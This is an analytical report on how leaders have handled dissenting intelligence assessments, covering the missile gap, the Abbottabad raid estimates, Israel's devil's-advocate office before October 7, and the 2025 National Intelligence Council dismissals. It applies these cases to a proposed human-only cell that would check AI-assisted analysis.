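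Eisenhower had a better reason, which he had given Senator Stuart Symington in August 1958. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he recalled the "great error" that estimators had made about Soviet bombers two years earlier. Garthoff reports that the agencies had accepted Air Force projections of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers. Eisenhower could therefore judge the Air Force's dissent by its record on a very similar question.

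Eisenhower took Soviet missiles seriously. At the January meeting he approved increasing the planned American ICBM force from 20 squadrons to 27, and the number of missile submarines from 9 to 12. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told the meeting that the Air Force's assumption about Soviet missile accuracy was reasonable if the Soviets were preparing to strike first. Officials also put considerable effort into checking the Air Force's claims. According to a Defense Department account, an interagency group reported in April 1960 that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was Tyuratam, the test range. A permanent group under an Air Force major then set out to examine every location where the Air Force suspected missiles. Eisenhower and Dulles clearly weighed the Air Force's dissent, and they were right not to follow it.

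The higher estimates found more support in Congress. Symington, a Democrat and former Secretary of the Air Force, had brought higher figures than Dulles's to the 1958 meeting. He had already taken Colonel Thomas Lanphier to see Dulles. Lanphier was an Air Force reservist and an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM, and his figures reportedly came from working-level intelligence officers. In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington wrote that Dulles had "heavily underrated" Soviet missile development.

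In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that the newest estimate covered what the Soviets would probably do, whereas earlier ones had covered what they could do. *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association, traces much of the public confusion to that difference. Symington told the Senate that the intelligence books behind the lower numbers had been "juggled so the budget books may be balanced", according to *Soviet Power Data Juggled to Balance Budget Symington Says*, a newspaper clipping in the CIA's files. A senator could not easily tell from outside whether the estimators had improved their method or given in to the budget office.

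The dispute also leaked to the press, where Democrats used it to argue that Eisenhower was spending too little on defence. John F. Kennedy made the same charge in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day shows that Kennedy knew of the official view, since Dulles had briefed him on Soviet missiles on July 23. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. In October Kennedy said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s.

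Thielmann cites a later study that concluded Kennedy had chosen to believe the Air Force's figures over what administration officials told him. Day judges Kennedy less harshly, because no satellite had yet ruled out large deployments in Siberia and a candidate could legitimately take the Air Force's side. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two additional appropriations that raised the defence budget by more than 15%, according to the publisher's description of Preble (2004), *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*. Preble argues that the new administration kept the myth alive to justify its military buildup. If so, the Air Force's figures were useful to Kennedy whether or not he believed them.

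The Air Force got some of this attention because of its standing. It had a seat on the board that approved the estimates, so its objections went into all four, and the 1959 estimate included a table of the Air Force's own figures. Early directors of central intelligence had left each service mainly responsible for intelligence in its own field. The Air Force also ran America's ICBMs, which gave it expertise and, as Thielmann points out, an institutional interest in a large Soviet threat.

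Standing explains only part of it, though. The Army and Navy sat on the same board and had the same right to add footnotes, but their low figures were of no use to politicians who wanted to accuse Eisenhower of neglect. A human-only cell would start with much less standing than any of the three services. But if its conclusion suited a faction in Congress, its dissent could still spread widely, whether or not it was right.

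### The compound in Abbottabad

Intelligence officers searching for bin Laden suspected that a man had been his courier, and followed him to a compound in Abbottabad. The man had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". That might have meant he was working for al-Qaeda again, but the analysts might have misread it, and the compound could have belonged to a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse.

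*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on journalists' accounts of what Obama heard in the spring of 2011 about whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The leader of the CIA team pursuing bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. Most people were at about 80%, though some were as low as 40% or even 30%. The lowest estimate came from a red team, a group of analysts told to argue against the case. Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and reportedly concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

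Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama was wrong to treat the odds as 50%, because that figure gives the low estimates extra influence. If the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% all seemed equally credible, he should have averaged them, which gives 69%. They would have given the red team less weight than the others, because its instructions biased its estimate downward. In a radio interview with WUSF (2014), Friedman called the lowest estimates "the least credible".

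They also object to lowering a probability estimate out of caution. A President who fears the consequences of a failed raid should demand a higher probability before ordering one rather than lower the estimate, because those consequences don't affect whether bin Laden is in the house.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument about the red team seems right, though limited. If a group must argue for a low number whatever the evidence, we can learn little from its estimate. The group's reasons can still be good, and Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that a red team may sometimes be more accurate than the consensus. Estimates from a human-only cell that had to disagree with every AI-assisted assessment would have the same problem.

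Others doubt that Obama reached 50/50. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, cites Obama's later remark about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and takes it to mean that he decided without knowing whether bin Laden was there. On that reading, Obama declined to pick a number, so he cannot have weighted the estimates badly. Either way, he ordered the raid despite the low estimates.

Bin Laden's presence also does not prove that 40% was a foolish estimate, since events with a 40% chance happen often. If an observer had initially trusted a forecaster who said 80% and one who said 40% equally, finding bin Laden there would make the first only twice as credible as the second. The Air Force's errors are much stronger evidence against its judgment, because it repeated them over several years and missed by a factor of ten or more.

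Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to settle such differences before they see the President. The analysts would judge one another's credibility, perhaps with a colleague acting as "synthesizer", and give him a single probability. They would also tell him how much it might change with new intelligence, which would help him decide whether to wait. In one of their examples, the estimate is 70% now, with a 35% chance of learning within a month that bin Laden is definitely there and a 15% chance of learning that he is not.

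A single number would also hide the dissent from the President. If the analysts turn 80% and 40% into 60%, he cannot tell whether everyone thinks the question is close or two groups have read the evidence in opposite ways. He would have no reason to ask the minority what it had noticed. A single number probably helps most when analysts disagree because of temperament, and does the most harm when the dissenters know a fact that the others have missed, as the Energy Department did about Iraq's rockets.

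### How far 40% should move a leader from 80%

Suppose one team tells a leader an event is 80% likely and another team says 40%. The right combined figure depends on how much the two teams' evidence overlaps.

If both teams have read the same reports and the leader trusts them equally, the combined estimate is about 60%. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain this with two urns of 100 marbles, one containing 80 red marbles and the other 40. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of drawing red. If the leader thinks the first team is twice as credible, the estimate rises to 67%.

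Averaging the teams' estimates goes wrong when they have different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% estimate of the chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing large quantities of arms and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns that its air force is holding big unannounced exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but anyone who knew both facts would give a higher estimate than either analyst.

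The calculation is easier in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. An 80% probability is odds of 4, and 40% is odds of two-thirds. The leader also needs a prior, the probability that both teams would have given before seeing any of their evidence. If the two bodies of evidence are independent once the true answer is fixed, then:

combined odds = (first team's odds × second team's odds) ÷ prior odds

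With a prior of 50%, the prior odds are 1 and the combined odds are 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7, which is a probability of 73%. With a prior of 20%, the prior odds are 1/4 and the combined odds are about 10.7, or 91%. In the second case, a leader who had heard 80% becomes more confident after hearing 40%, because the second team also started at 20% and its evidence also favoured the event, though less strongly than the first team's did. In the example of the two neighbours, the same formula gives about 84%.

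Real teams usually share some of their evidence. The leader should then divide by the odds that the shared evidence alone would justify, to avoid counting that evidence twice. The next table keeps the prior at 20% and the teams' estimates at 80% and 40%.

| What the two teams share | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Only the 20% prior | 91% |
| Reports that alone would justify 50% | 73% |
| Reports that alone would justify 60% | 64% |
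| All their evidence | about 60%, by averaging |

The formula does not apply to the last row. Two teams with the same prior and the same evidence would agree if both reasoned perfectly, so any disagreement must come from their judgment. Since either team could be wrong, averaging their estimates is sensible.

Research on forecasting supports this general pattern. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) model forecasters whose information partly overlaps. They show that the best adjustment to the average forecast, usually toward 0 or 100%, depends on the overlap. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that such adjustments have improved forecasts in practice, and that the best adjustment is larger when the forecasters share less information.

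### What a human-only cell adds

The human-only cell reads and writes without AI, but in most disputes its members would work from the same intercepts, images and agents' reports as everyone else. Software may have selected or translated some of that material before it reached them. They would probably also have the same training and starting assumptions. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) notes that experts often have similar training or use similar models, and that shared information can even justify a combined forecast less extreme than the average.

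Morell said people in the Abbottabad debate differed even though "we are all looking at the same things", and he attributed the differences mostly to past experience. His own experience of the debate over Iraq's weapons had left him wary of concluding too much from partial evidence.

Overlap can also be hard to see. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see a different past flip, both heads, and each puts the chance of heads tomorrow at two-thirds. The odds formula combines these into 80%, but the correct answer is 75%, because both flips came from the same coin and so are not fully separate evidence about tomorrow. Similarly, two agents' reports can look separate when both agents heard the story from the same colonel.

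Averaging two teams' estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. If a leader averages the estimates of two equally accurate teams whose errors are uncorrelated, the typical error falls by about 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls by only about 5%. Both correlations are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one between human-only and AI-assisted analysts.

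Averaging the missile estimates does not correct them, because everyone lacked the same evidence. The three figures from August 1960 in the table average 133 missiles, still more than thirty times the real number. Satellites solved that problem, which another group of analysts reading the same files probably would not have done.

A human-only cell can still be valuable when it has no evidence of its own. It may catch errors the AI-assisted team did not know it had made, such as a line that a language model skipped or a doubt that the model removed when it tidied the draft. The Army and Navy had no secret source on Soviet missiles either. They came closer to the truth because they treated the repeated failure to find missiles as evidence. Eisenhower could not have used a formula to identify them as the better dissenters. He would have had to examine their reasons. A leader given estimates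 of 80% and 40% should therefore ask the cell what it has seen that the other team has not. If it has seen nothing more, the leader should ask which report the two teams read differently, and why.

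## Israel's devil's-advocate office and the warnings before October 2023

Israel has had something close to a standing dissent cell for about fifty years. Aman, the military intelligence directorate, leads the country's strategic assessments, and its small control department exists to challenge them. Israelis often call the department *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". In September 2023 its head warned in writing that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation with Israel. On October 7 Hamas fighters broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostage.

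The department differs from a human-only cell because its job is to disagree, whatever tools its officers use. But it has its own route to decision-makers, which is what such a cell would need most.

### A remedy for 1973

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, taking it largely by surprise. Uri Bar-Joseph, a scholar of that failure quoted in Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026), says that many people inside military intelligence (Aman) had warned of the danger, but its chief, Eli Zeira, ignored them. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, considered Aman's dominance a primary cause of the failure. As Roll (2025) recounts in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, the commission wanted an intelligence adviser to the prime minister from outside the army, a stronger research unit in the foreign ministry, and a new analysis unit in Mossad, the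 foreign intelligence service. It also wanted Aman to confine itself to military questions. Most of these proposals had no lasting effect, as Aman resisted and political leaders had little interest in forcing the change.

The control department, which left Aman's authority intact, lasted. *The Devil's Advocate*, a Hebrew book by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023), covers its history. The United States considered a similar body after the same war but never created one. Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* describes how a proposal by William Colby, then head of the CIA, ended without a decision but helped inspire the Red Cell the CIA set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

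Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division, described the department's work in a paper for Brookings. The department criticises the research division's products and writes papers that argue against them. It also writes about sudden changes for the worse that nobody in the defence establishment expects. Its memos go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so the analysts it criticises cannot stop them. Kuperwasser says that its staff are experienced officers with a reputation for original thinking and that the analysts respect them.

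Sternberg and his co-authors are less sure that the department is respected. They report that many people doubt its value, including heads of the research bodies it is supposed to check. Colonel Shlomo Kashi, a veteran of the department, told them that its views rested on hypotheses, which opponents used against it in discussions, and that it was much better at analysing than persuading. A department that argues for what others have overlooked will often have less evidence than they do, so any such department may face this complaint.

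The department has been right before, but its assessment had no effect. During the 2006 Lebanon war, a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli warship whose anti-missile system was switched off. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, the devil's advocate had argued from reports that Hezbollah had such missiles, but naval intelligence had denied it.

### Two notes and two speeches

The public knows about the department's 2023 warnings mainly from a letter its head wrote on December 3, after the attack. Israel's Channel 12 obtained the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises it. The officer, whom the report does not name, sent out notes on September 21 and September 26. He made the same argument at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment on September 26 and at a weekly debate before the head of military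 intelligence the next day.

The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The officer argued that Hamas now had a reason to fight because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. He wrote that both notes had gone to every decision-maker in the army and the political leadership.

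If his account is accurate, the dissent reached its readers about as well as it could have. It went out in writing twice, and he presented it at a debate that the head of military intelligence attended. The Times of Israel reports no reply, no request for more work and no change in the assessment. There is also no sign that the recipients had to answer, as some dissent procedures require. It is not known whether Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu read either note.

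The notes had a weakness that has received less attention. By the officer's own summary, his thesis concerned Hamas's motives and the likely timing, and he did not claim to have predicted a mass ground invasion. A reader who accepted every word might have prepared for rocket fire, which is how earlier confrontations with Hamas had often begun. The evidence for an invasion was elsewhere in the system.

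### The sergeant and the border observers

In the spring of 2022 the Israeli army obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack, which it called "Jericho Wall". A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, later compared the plan with Hamas's exercises and concluded that its forces were rehearsing it. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, identify the analyst only as Sergeant V. In late September or early October 2023, V emailed the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border with Gaza, and other senior intelligence officers. V wrote that Hamas had forces that knew how to carry out the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". V borrowed the prophet Ezekiel's image of a watchman who sees the sword coming and must sound the horn.

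A lieutenant colonel replied to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." The New York Times, apparently describing the same dispute, reported in November 2023 that a senior officer had praised the analysis that July but thought the exercise did not show that Hamas could carry out the plan. He advised waiting patiently. He had read the warning and gave a reason for rejecting it, so by this report's standard for leaders he weighed it, though badly. He was several ranks below anyone who could have put the country on alert.

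Others besides V saw the pattern. On September 19, 2023, the Gaza Division circulated a document titled "Detailed Training", which described Hamas exercises for a large raid and plans to seize 200 to 250 hostages. The Jewish Chronicle, citing the Israeli broadcaster Kan, reports that at least some senior intelligence officials learned of the document, but does not name them.

The border observers, most of them young women soldiers, watched the Gaza fence through cameras and reported what they saw. Hanauer and Connell write that many of them correctly told their superiors that Hamas was preparing a large attack, and that many of the junior analysts and observers who had raised the alarm died on October 7. Testimony quoted by The Media Line describes broken cameras and holes in the barrier that nobody fixed. The evidence of how officers responded to the observers comes mostly from such recollections,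 whereas V's exchange survives in writing.

The control department was arguing from Hamas's motives and V from its exercises. These are largely separate kinds of evidence, so they are more valuable together. As an invented example, say an attack within the next few months had seemed 5% likely, the department's notes alone justified raising this to 15%, and V's email alone justified 20%. If the two arguments were independent, the odds formula used above for two teams' estimates gives about 46%. No published account shows anyone having both documents and combining them. The control department had the right to send out its own papers, but that was of limited use if nobody had sent it V's email.

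### Where the warnings stopped

Israel still has no independent account of the failure, as The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7* noted in October 2026. The table therefore relies on leaks, press reports and the army's own reviews, and "furthest stage" means the furthest stage these sources support.

| Warning | Known recipients | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| "Jericho Wall" plan, 2022 | A General Staff meeting | Weighed; officers received orders to prepare, but nothing followed |
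| Research chief's letters, March and July 2023 | Netanyahu | Delivered |
| Border observers' reports, 2023 | Their superiors | Delivered to those superiors |
| "Detailed Training", September 19 | Some senior intelligence officials | Delivered to those officials |
| Control department's notes and speeches, September 21–27 | Military and political decision-makers, according to their author | Heard by the head of military intelligence |
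| Sergeant V's warnings, July to October | Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others | Weighed and rejected well below the top |

The captured plan, "Jericho Wall", prompted a stronger official response than any of the dissents. *From security chiefs to Arab leaders* (Fox, 2026) reports that Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's operations division, led a secret meeting about it on July 27, 2022. Participants received orders to prepare for a war on the basis of the plan, but nobody carried them out. Herzi Halevi, who was chief of staff when Hamas attacked, learned of the plan only two weeks into the war, although he had earlier led both military intelligence and the Southern Command. A leader can therefore take a warning seriously without leaving his successors any better prepared.

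Netanyahu received more general warnings. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Intelligence Predicted Hamas Attack, Netanyahu Ignored Warning* reports that the head of Aman's research division wrote to him in March and July 2023, warning that Israel's domestic political crisis was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to risk an attack. These warnings were not dissents, because they came from the division responsible for the main assessment. A warning that covers three enemies also gives a prime minister little reason to examine Gaza closely.

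In September 2026 Haaretz reported that the president of the United Arab Emirates had told Netanyahu, about a week and a half before the attack, that Hamas's leader in Gaza was planning a major operation. According to Fox's summary, the call lasted about 45 minutes and the heads of the security services never heard of the warning. *3 years on, Israelis grapple with reports Netanyahu was warned* (Estrin, Lonsdorf and Bashir, 2026) describes the public argument over this and similar reports. Netanyahu's office denied in 2023 that Egypt had warned him, and no independent inquiry has tested any of these claims. If the Haaretz report is true, Netanyahu had evidence for the control department's thesis in the same days that the department was trying to persuade people of it.

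### Why officers discounted the warnings

Low rank helps to explain why V's warning stopped so early, but it cannot explain why the warnings that got higher changed nothing. Hanauer and Connell blame a rigid hierarchy in which senior officers stifled dissent, especially from female analysts and observers. A sergeant had to persuade a lieutenant colonel before anyone higher would consider the matter. But more senior people fared little better, including the head of the control department, who could speak directly to the chief of military intelligence. In May 2023 the Southern Command's intelligence officer, a colonel, warned that Unit 8200 was collecting too little on Gaza, and Roll writes that the gaps remained.

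Repeated false alarms gave officers a more defensible reason for doubt. On the night before the attack, fighters in Hamas's elite Nukhba force activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Israel Hayom (2024) reports that every earlier activation had turned out to be an exercise. This time the fighters activated far more cards over a wider area, but officers still assumed it was another exercise.

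The reasoning has some basis. In an invented example, an enemy attacks on one night in 1,000, and a certain signal precedes every attack but also appears on 5% of ordinary nights. An attack then follows only about one signal in 51, so an officer who expects nothing to happen will nearly always be right. But a 2% chance of an invasion still justifies small precautions, such as calling commanders back from leave. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, the army recalled senior commanders at the brigade level when it finally raised the alert, but let battalion commanders stay at home.

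Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real. The Jerusalem Post, citing the army's own probes, reported that the army learned during the war that Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Israeli intelligence had missed all three. If any of the earlier signals appeared on those occasions, officers who classified them as exercises drew the wrong lesson from an attack that Hamas had called off. A dissenter who warned of such an attack would have a worse record than deserved, because the warning would count as a false alarm.

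The army's reviews put the most weight on Aman's assumption that Israel's strength deterred Hamas and that the Hamas leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. According to Roll's account of the findings published in early 2025, contradictory information was available, even in the last hours, but officers did not use it to question the assumption. Politicians shared the assumption and had partly originated it, since Netanyahu's governments had built their Palestinian policy on Hamas being contained. Stein (2024), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, argues that most explanations neglect this political side, and that leaders' worldviews and priorities explain whether and when they challenge their intelligence services. If Netanyahu had wanted to challenge Aman in September 2023, he would have had the control department's notes to draw on.

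Bar-Joseph thinks the uniformity of opinion was worse in 2023 than in 1973, when Zeira overruled many doubters. He told Milshtein that in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong along with its head. Roll likewise finds no senior figure who promoted a different view for months. This uniformity probably matters more than the department's formal rights. A leader can easily treat one dissenting office as an outlier, and if every other officer he asks gives him the same answer, he will feel that he has checked.

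Israeli leaders relied on technology as well as on this assumption. In 2021 Israel had finished a new barrier around Gaza with underground sensors, radar, cameras and remotely controlled guns. Hanauer and Connell list heavy reliance on technology for tactical warning among the failures, and say that leaders also believed Hamas lacked the means for a large attack. To anyone who trusted the barrier, V's exercises would have looked like practice for something impossible. The lack of visible activity was also reassuring. Ynetnews writes that the border was so calm on October 6 that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in the daily report.

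Major General Roni Numa, whom the chief of staff appointed to investigate the handling of "Jericho Wall", first spoke publicly about his findings in 2026. He was "very shocked" to learn that serious people in the units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists who understood the culture of the people they listened to (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). His account comes closest to the worry about AI-assisted assessments, but it concerns who processed the raw material rather than who advised the leaders, and it does not show that the software caused anyone to reject V's warning. Israeli experiments on soldiers who use targeting software are better evidence of how people respond to a machine's advice.

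Specialists still disagree about how much intelligence was missing. In *Between Two Failures*, Bar-Joseph argues that the 2023 failure was to a large extent also one of collection, because the agencies had neglected critical sources. Kuperwasser, in a Hebrew article on the "perfect storm" behind the attack, says that the agencies had the information but could not judge its meaning. A dissent cell can help analysts interpret the information they have, but it can do very little about information that was never collected, as with the Soviet missiles that nobody had photographed.

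### Does a permanent dissenter become easy to ignore?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether it matters that a dissenter means what he says. In one experiment, described in Spirituality & Health (2018), each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments from three other people, all of which the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this dissent was sincere, while others saw the same arguments but learned that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, which the researchers counted and sorted into the participants' own ideas and paraphrases of what they had read.

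The assigned devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held, while authentic dissent did more to make them think in new directions. The difference came entirely from what people believed about the speaker.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then looked at the number and quality of the solutions people produced. It compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. The authentic dissenter did better than all three. The last comparison is the most troubling for the control department, because its head evidently believed what he wrote in September 2023. People who knew that arguing the opposite was his job may still have discounted his argument.

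Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that one cannot really argue with somebody who is pretending. She also says a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think, even when the challenger is wrong. Her experiments measured thoughts and solutions in short exchanges and did not involve a head of government or an office that had been objecting for decades. They make it plausible that the role itself reduces a dissenter's influence, but they cannot show how large that effect was in Israel.

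Leaders also have a purely statistical reason to discount a permanent dissenter. Suppose that 10% of a directorate's assessments are badly wrong, and one office dissents from 80% of the wrong assessments and 60% of the sound ones. When it dissents, the chance that the assessment is wrong rises only from 10% to about 13%. Another office dissents from half of the wrong assessments and 5% of the sound ones, so its dissent raises the chance to about 53%. The second office misses more of the wrong assessments, but a busy leader has much more reason to read its objections.

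Sternberg and his co-authors think the department's job is to draw attention to the exception, and they reject accuracy as the test of its work. If it were more accurate than the research division, they point out, Aman should simply replace the division with it. That fairly explains why the department should exist, and a department that is usually wrong could still be worth having. But a leader deciding on a particular evening how far to trust a particular note needs to know how often such notes prove right.

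A human-only cell could avoid some of this trouble because its rule would govern how it works, not what it concludes. It could agree in writing with the AI-assisted assessment most of the time, which would make its rare objections informative in a way that a devil's advocate's cannot be. It would lose that advantage if its members felt they had to justify the cell's existence by finding something to dispute.

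## The rules made after Iraq and the dismissals of 2025

Israel responded to the surprise attack of 1973 by creating an office to disagree, whereas the United States responded to the September 11 attacks and its errors about Iraq's weapons mostly by writing rules. In 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI), set standards for analysis, and created an ombudsman to whom analysts could complain. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) quotes a Senate staff member who worked on the law as saying that the standards and the ombudsman were a response to suspicions that analysts had politicised their work on Iraq, bending it to suit a policy.

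### What the rules require

The detailed standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), and has since made only technical amendments. *Analytic Standards* states that analytic products "should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses." It also states that significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who read intelligence.

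The words "such as" help a human-only cell because they allow the directive to cover a disagreement inside a single agency. But the directive does not specify who decides whether a difference is significant. It also says that each product should open with a clear main message and arrive in time to act on. A manager who disliked a cell's dissent could hold it back for being late or unclear without mentioning its conclusion.

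The ombudsman, now called the ombuds, is a senior ODNI official who cannot hold any other post there. Analysts can complain to the ombuds in confidence about bias or political pressure. The ombuds can advise them, arbitrate, make recommendations or open an inquiry, but has no stated power to change an assessment or make anyone read one.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Law on the National Intelligence Council | The council | Include alternative views when it considers this appropriate |
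| Directive 203, standards | Analysts in all the intelligence agencies | Assess plausible alternatives and tell readers about significant differences |
| Directive 203, agency heads | Heads of those agencies | Ensure that products meet the standards, and name someone to hear analysts' concerns |
| Directive 203, ombuds | The ombuds | Be available to analysts, and keep their complaints confidential |

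These rules govern only what intelligence officials send. They do not require a president, a cabinet secretary or a White House aide to read a dissent, let alone answer it.

### The question about Tren de Aragua

Tren de Aragua is a gang that formed in a Venezuelan prison around 2007 and has spread through the Americas. In January 2025 the new Trump administration asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang. Curlee (2026), then a National Security Council official, recalls in *What They Want to Hear* passing on the request from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. Its wording nearly matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the government remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it.

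The council answered in memos dated February 26 and April 7. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, a think-tank commentary, describes both. The council judged that Nicolás Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The evidence included the gang's loose structure and past police action against it. On Directive 203's scale, "probably" means 55–80%, so the council left at least a 20% chance that a policy of cooperation existed.

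The FBI partly dissented. Its analysts agreed with the main judgment but thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies abroad. They relied on interviews with Venezuelans detained in the United States. Most of the other agencies did not believe these accounts, because the detainees had reasons to say what their questioners wanted to hear. Those agencies also saw none of the messages or payments that a directed operation should have produced.

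The April memo followed nearly all of the directive's rules for analysis. It included the FBI's view, half a page on how analysts had judged the sources, and a list of developments that might change the analysts' minds. Unlike in the cases of Iraq's tubes and Israel's warnings, the main assessment was unwelcome to the leader and the dissent suited him.

Seventeen days after the first memo, on March 15, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act. He proclaimed that the gang was acting "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime". That contradicted the council and went further than the FBI had. It is unclear how the White House discussed the memo before he signed, or whether Trump weighed it or even saw it.

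Government lawyers also took up the FBI's view in court. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), the government's brief in a deportation appeal relied on an FBI assessment on six pages, and the government did not submit the council's memo. The ACLU represented the detainees, so it had a motive to complain, but a judge could easily check its page references. As with the Air Force's missile numbers, a minority view spread because it was useful to somebody. Nothing public shows that anyone compared the FBI's reasons with those of the other agencies before the government used its conclusion.

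### The request to rethink

The New York Times revealed the February memo on March 20, and the Justice Department announced a criminal leak investigation the next day. On March 24 Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to DNI Tulsi Gabbard, emailed Michael Collins, the council's acting chair. Savage, Barnes and Haberman report in the Times that Kent asked for a "rethink" and wanted a new assessment reflecting "basic common sense" by the end of the week. Kent argued that flooding the country with migrants was a hostile act even if Venezuela "isn't specifically tasking or enabling" the gang, an argument that came close to conceding the council's point.

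On April 3 Kent wrote that the analysts needed to do some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning the President. In the same exchange he insisted that his requests were not political.

Accounts of what Collins did next differ, though in each the central finding survived. Curlee writes that Collins "held firm", and Curlee and Feinberg write that he refused to rethink the assessment. Savage and colleagues report in the Times that he agreed to start a new assessment, worked with Kent on the text and accepted some edits. Kent was reportedly happy with the result and ordered it declassified, although it still contradicted the President. The Times account seems more reliable on this point, since it draws on people who knew the emails and gives specific dates.

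ODNI released the memo on May 5 under a freedom-of-information request. Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, eight days later.

### Correcting bias or punishing it

Gabbard's office gave several reasons for the dismissals. Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025) reports that officials cited whistleblower complaints accusing Collins of "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda. Gabbard's deputy chief of staff said that the two had politicised intelligence and that someone had illegally leaked one of the council's products. *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (Klepper, 2025) reports that the office said they were fired because they opposed Trump, but offered no examples.

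Part of the administration's defence is sound. Policymakers often ask analysts to look again at a judgment, and CSIS considers this healthy. Nearly a month had passed since the first memo, and Kent may have wanted the council to consider newer interviews with detained migrants. An official who had read the messages said Kent was giving his own assessment and asking the analysts to consider migration under President Biden, according to a Times story quoted by Davis, in *Analyst Was Told To Redo Findings on Venezuelans*. Kent's decision to declassify the memo is also evidence against the idea that he wanted to hide its conclusion.

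The administration also argues that earlier analysis was slanted. In February 2026 John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products. According to the CIA (2026), a presidential advisory board selected them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review agreed that they fell short. The agency published redacted versions of three, including a 2020 paper on how shortages of contraceptives might harm economic development. Curlee, though a severe critic, accepts that Ratcliffe's separate review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found real problems. The assessment's drafters worked to a tight deadline and included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump, over senior analysts' objections.

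Critics answer that the corrections are one-sided. Lawfare points out that one of the retracted papers, on women in violent white extremist movements, dealt with groups that the first Trump administration had named in its own counterterrorism strategy. Himes (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Gabbard about the dismissals in *Letter from Ranking Member Himes to DNI Regarding NIC*. He said that an accusation of bias against career officers requires supporting evidence, and that without it staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the President.

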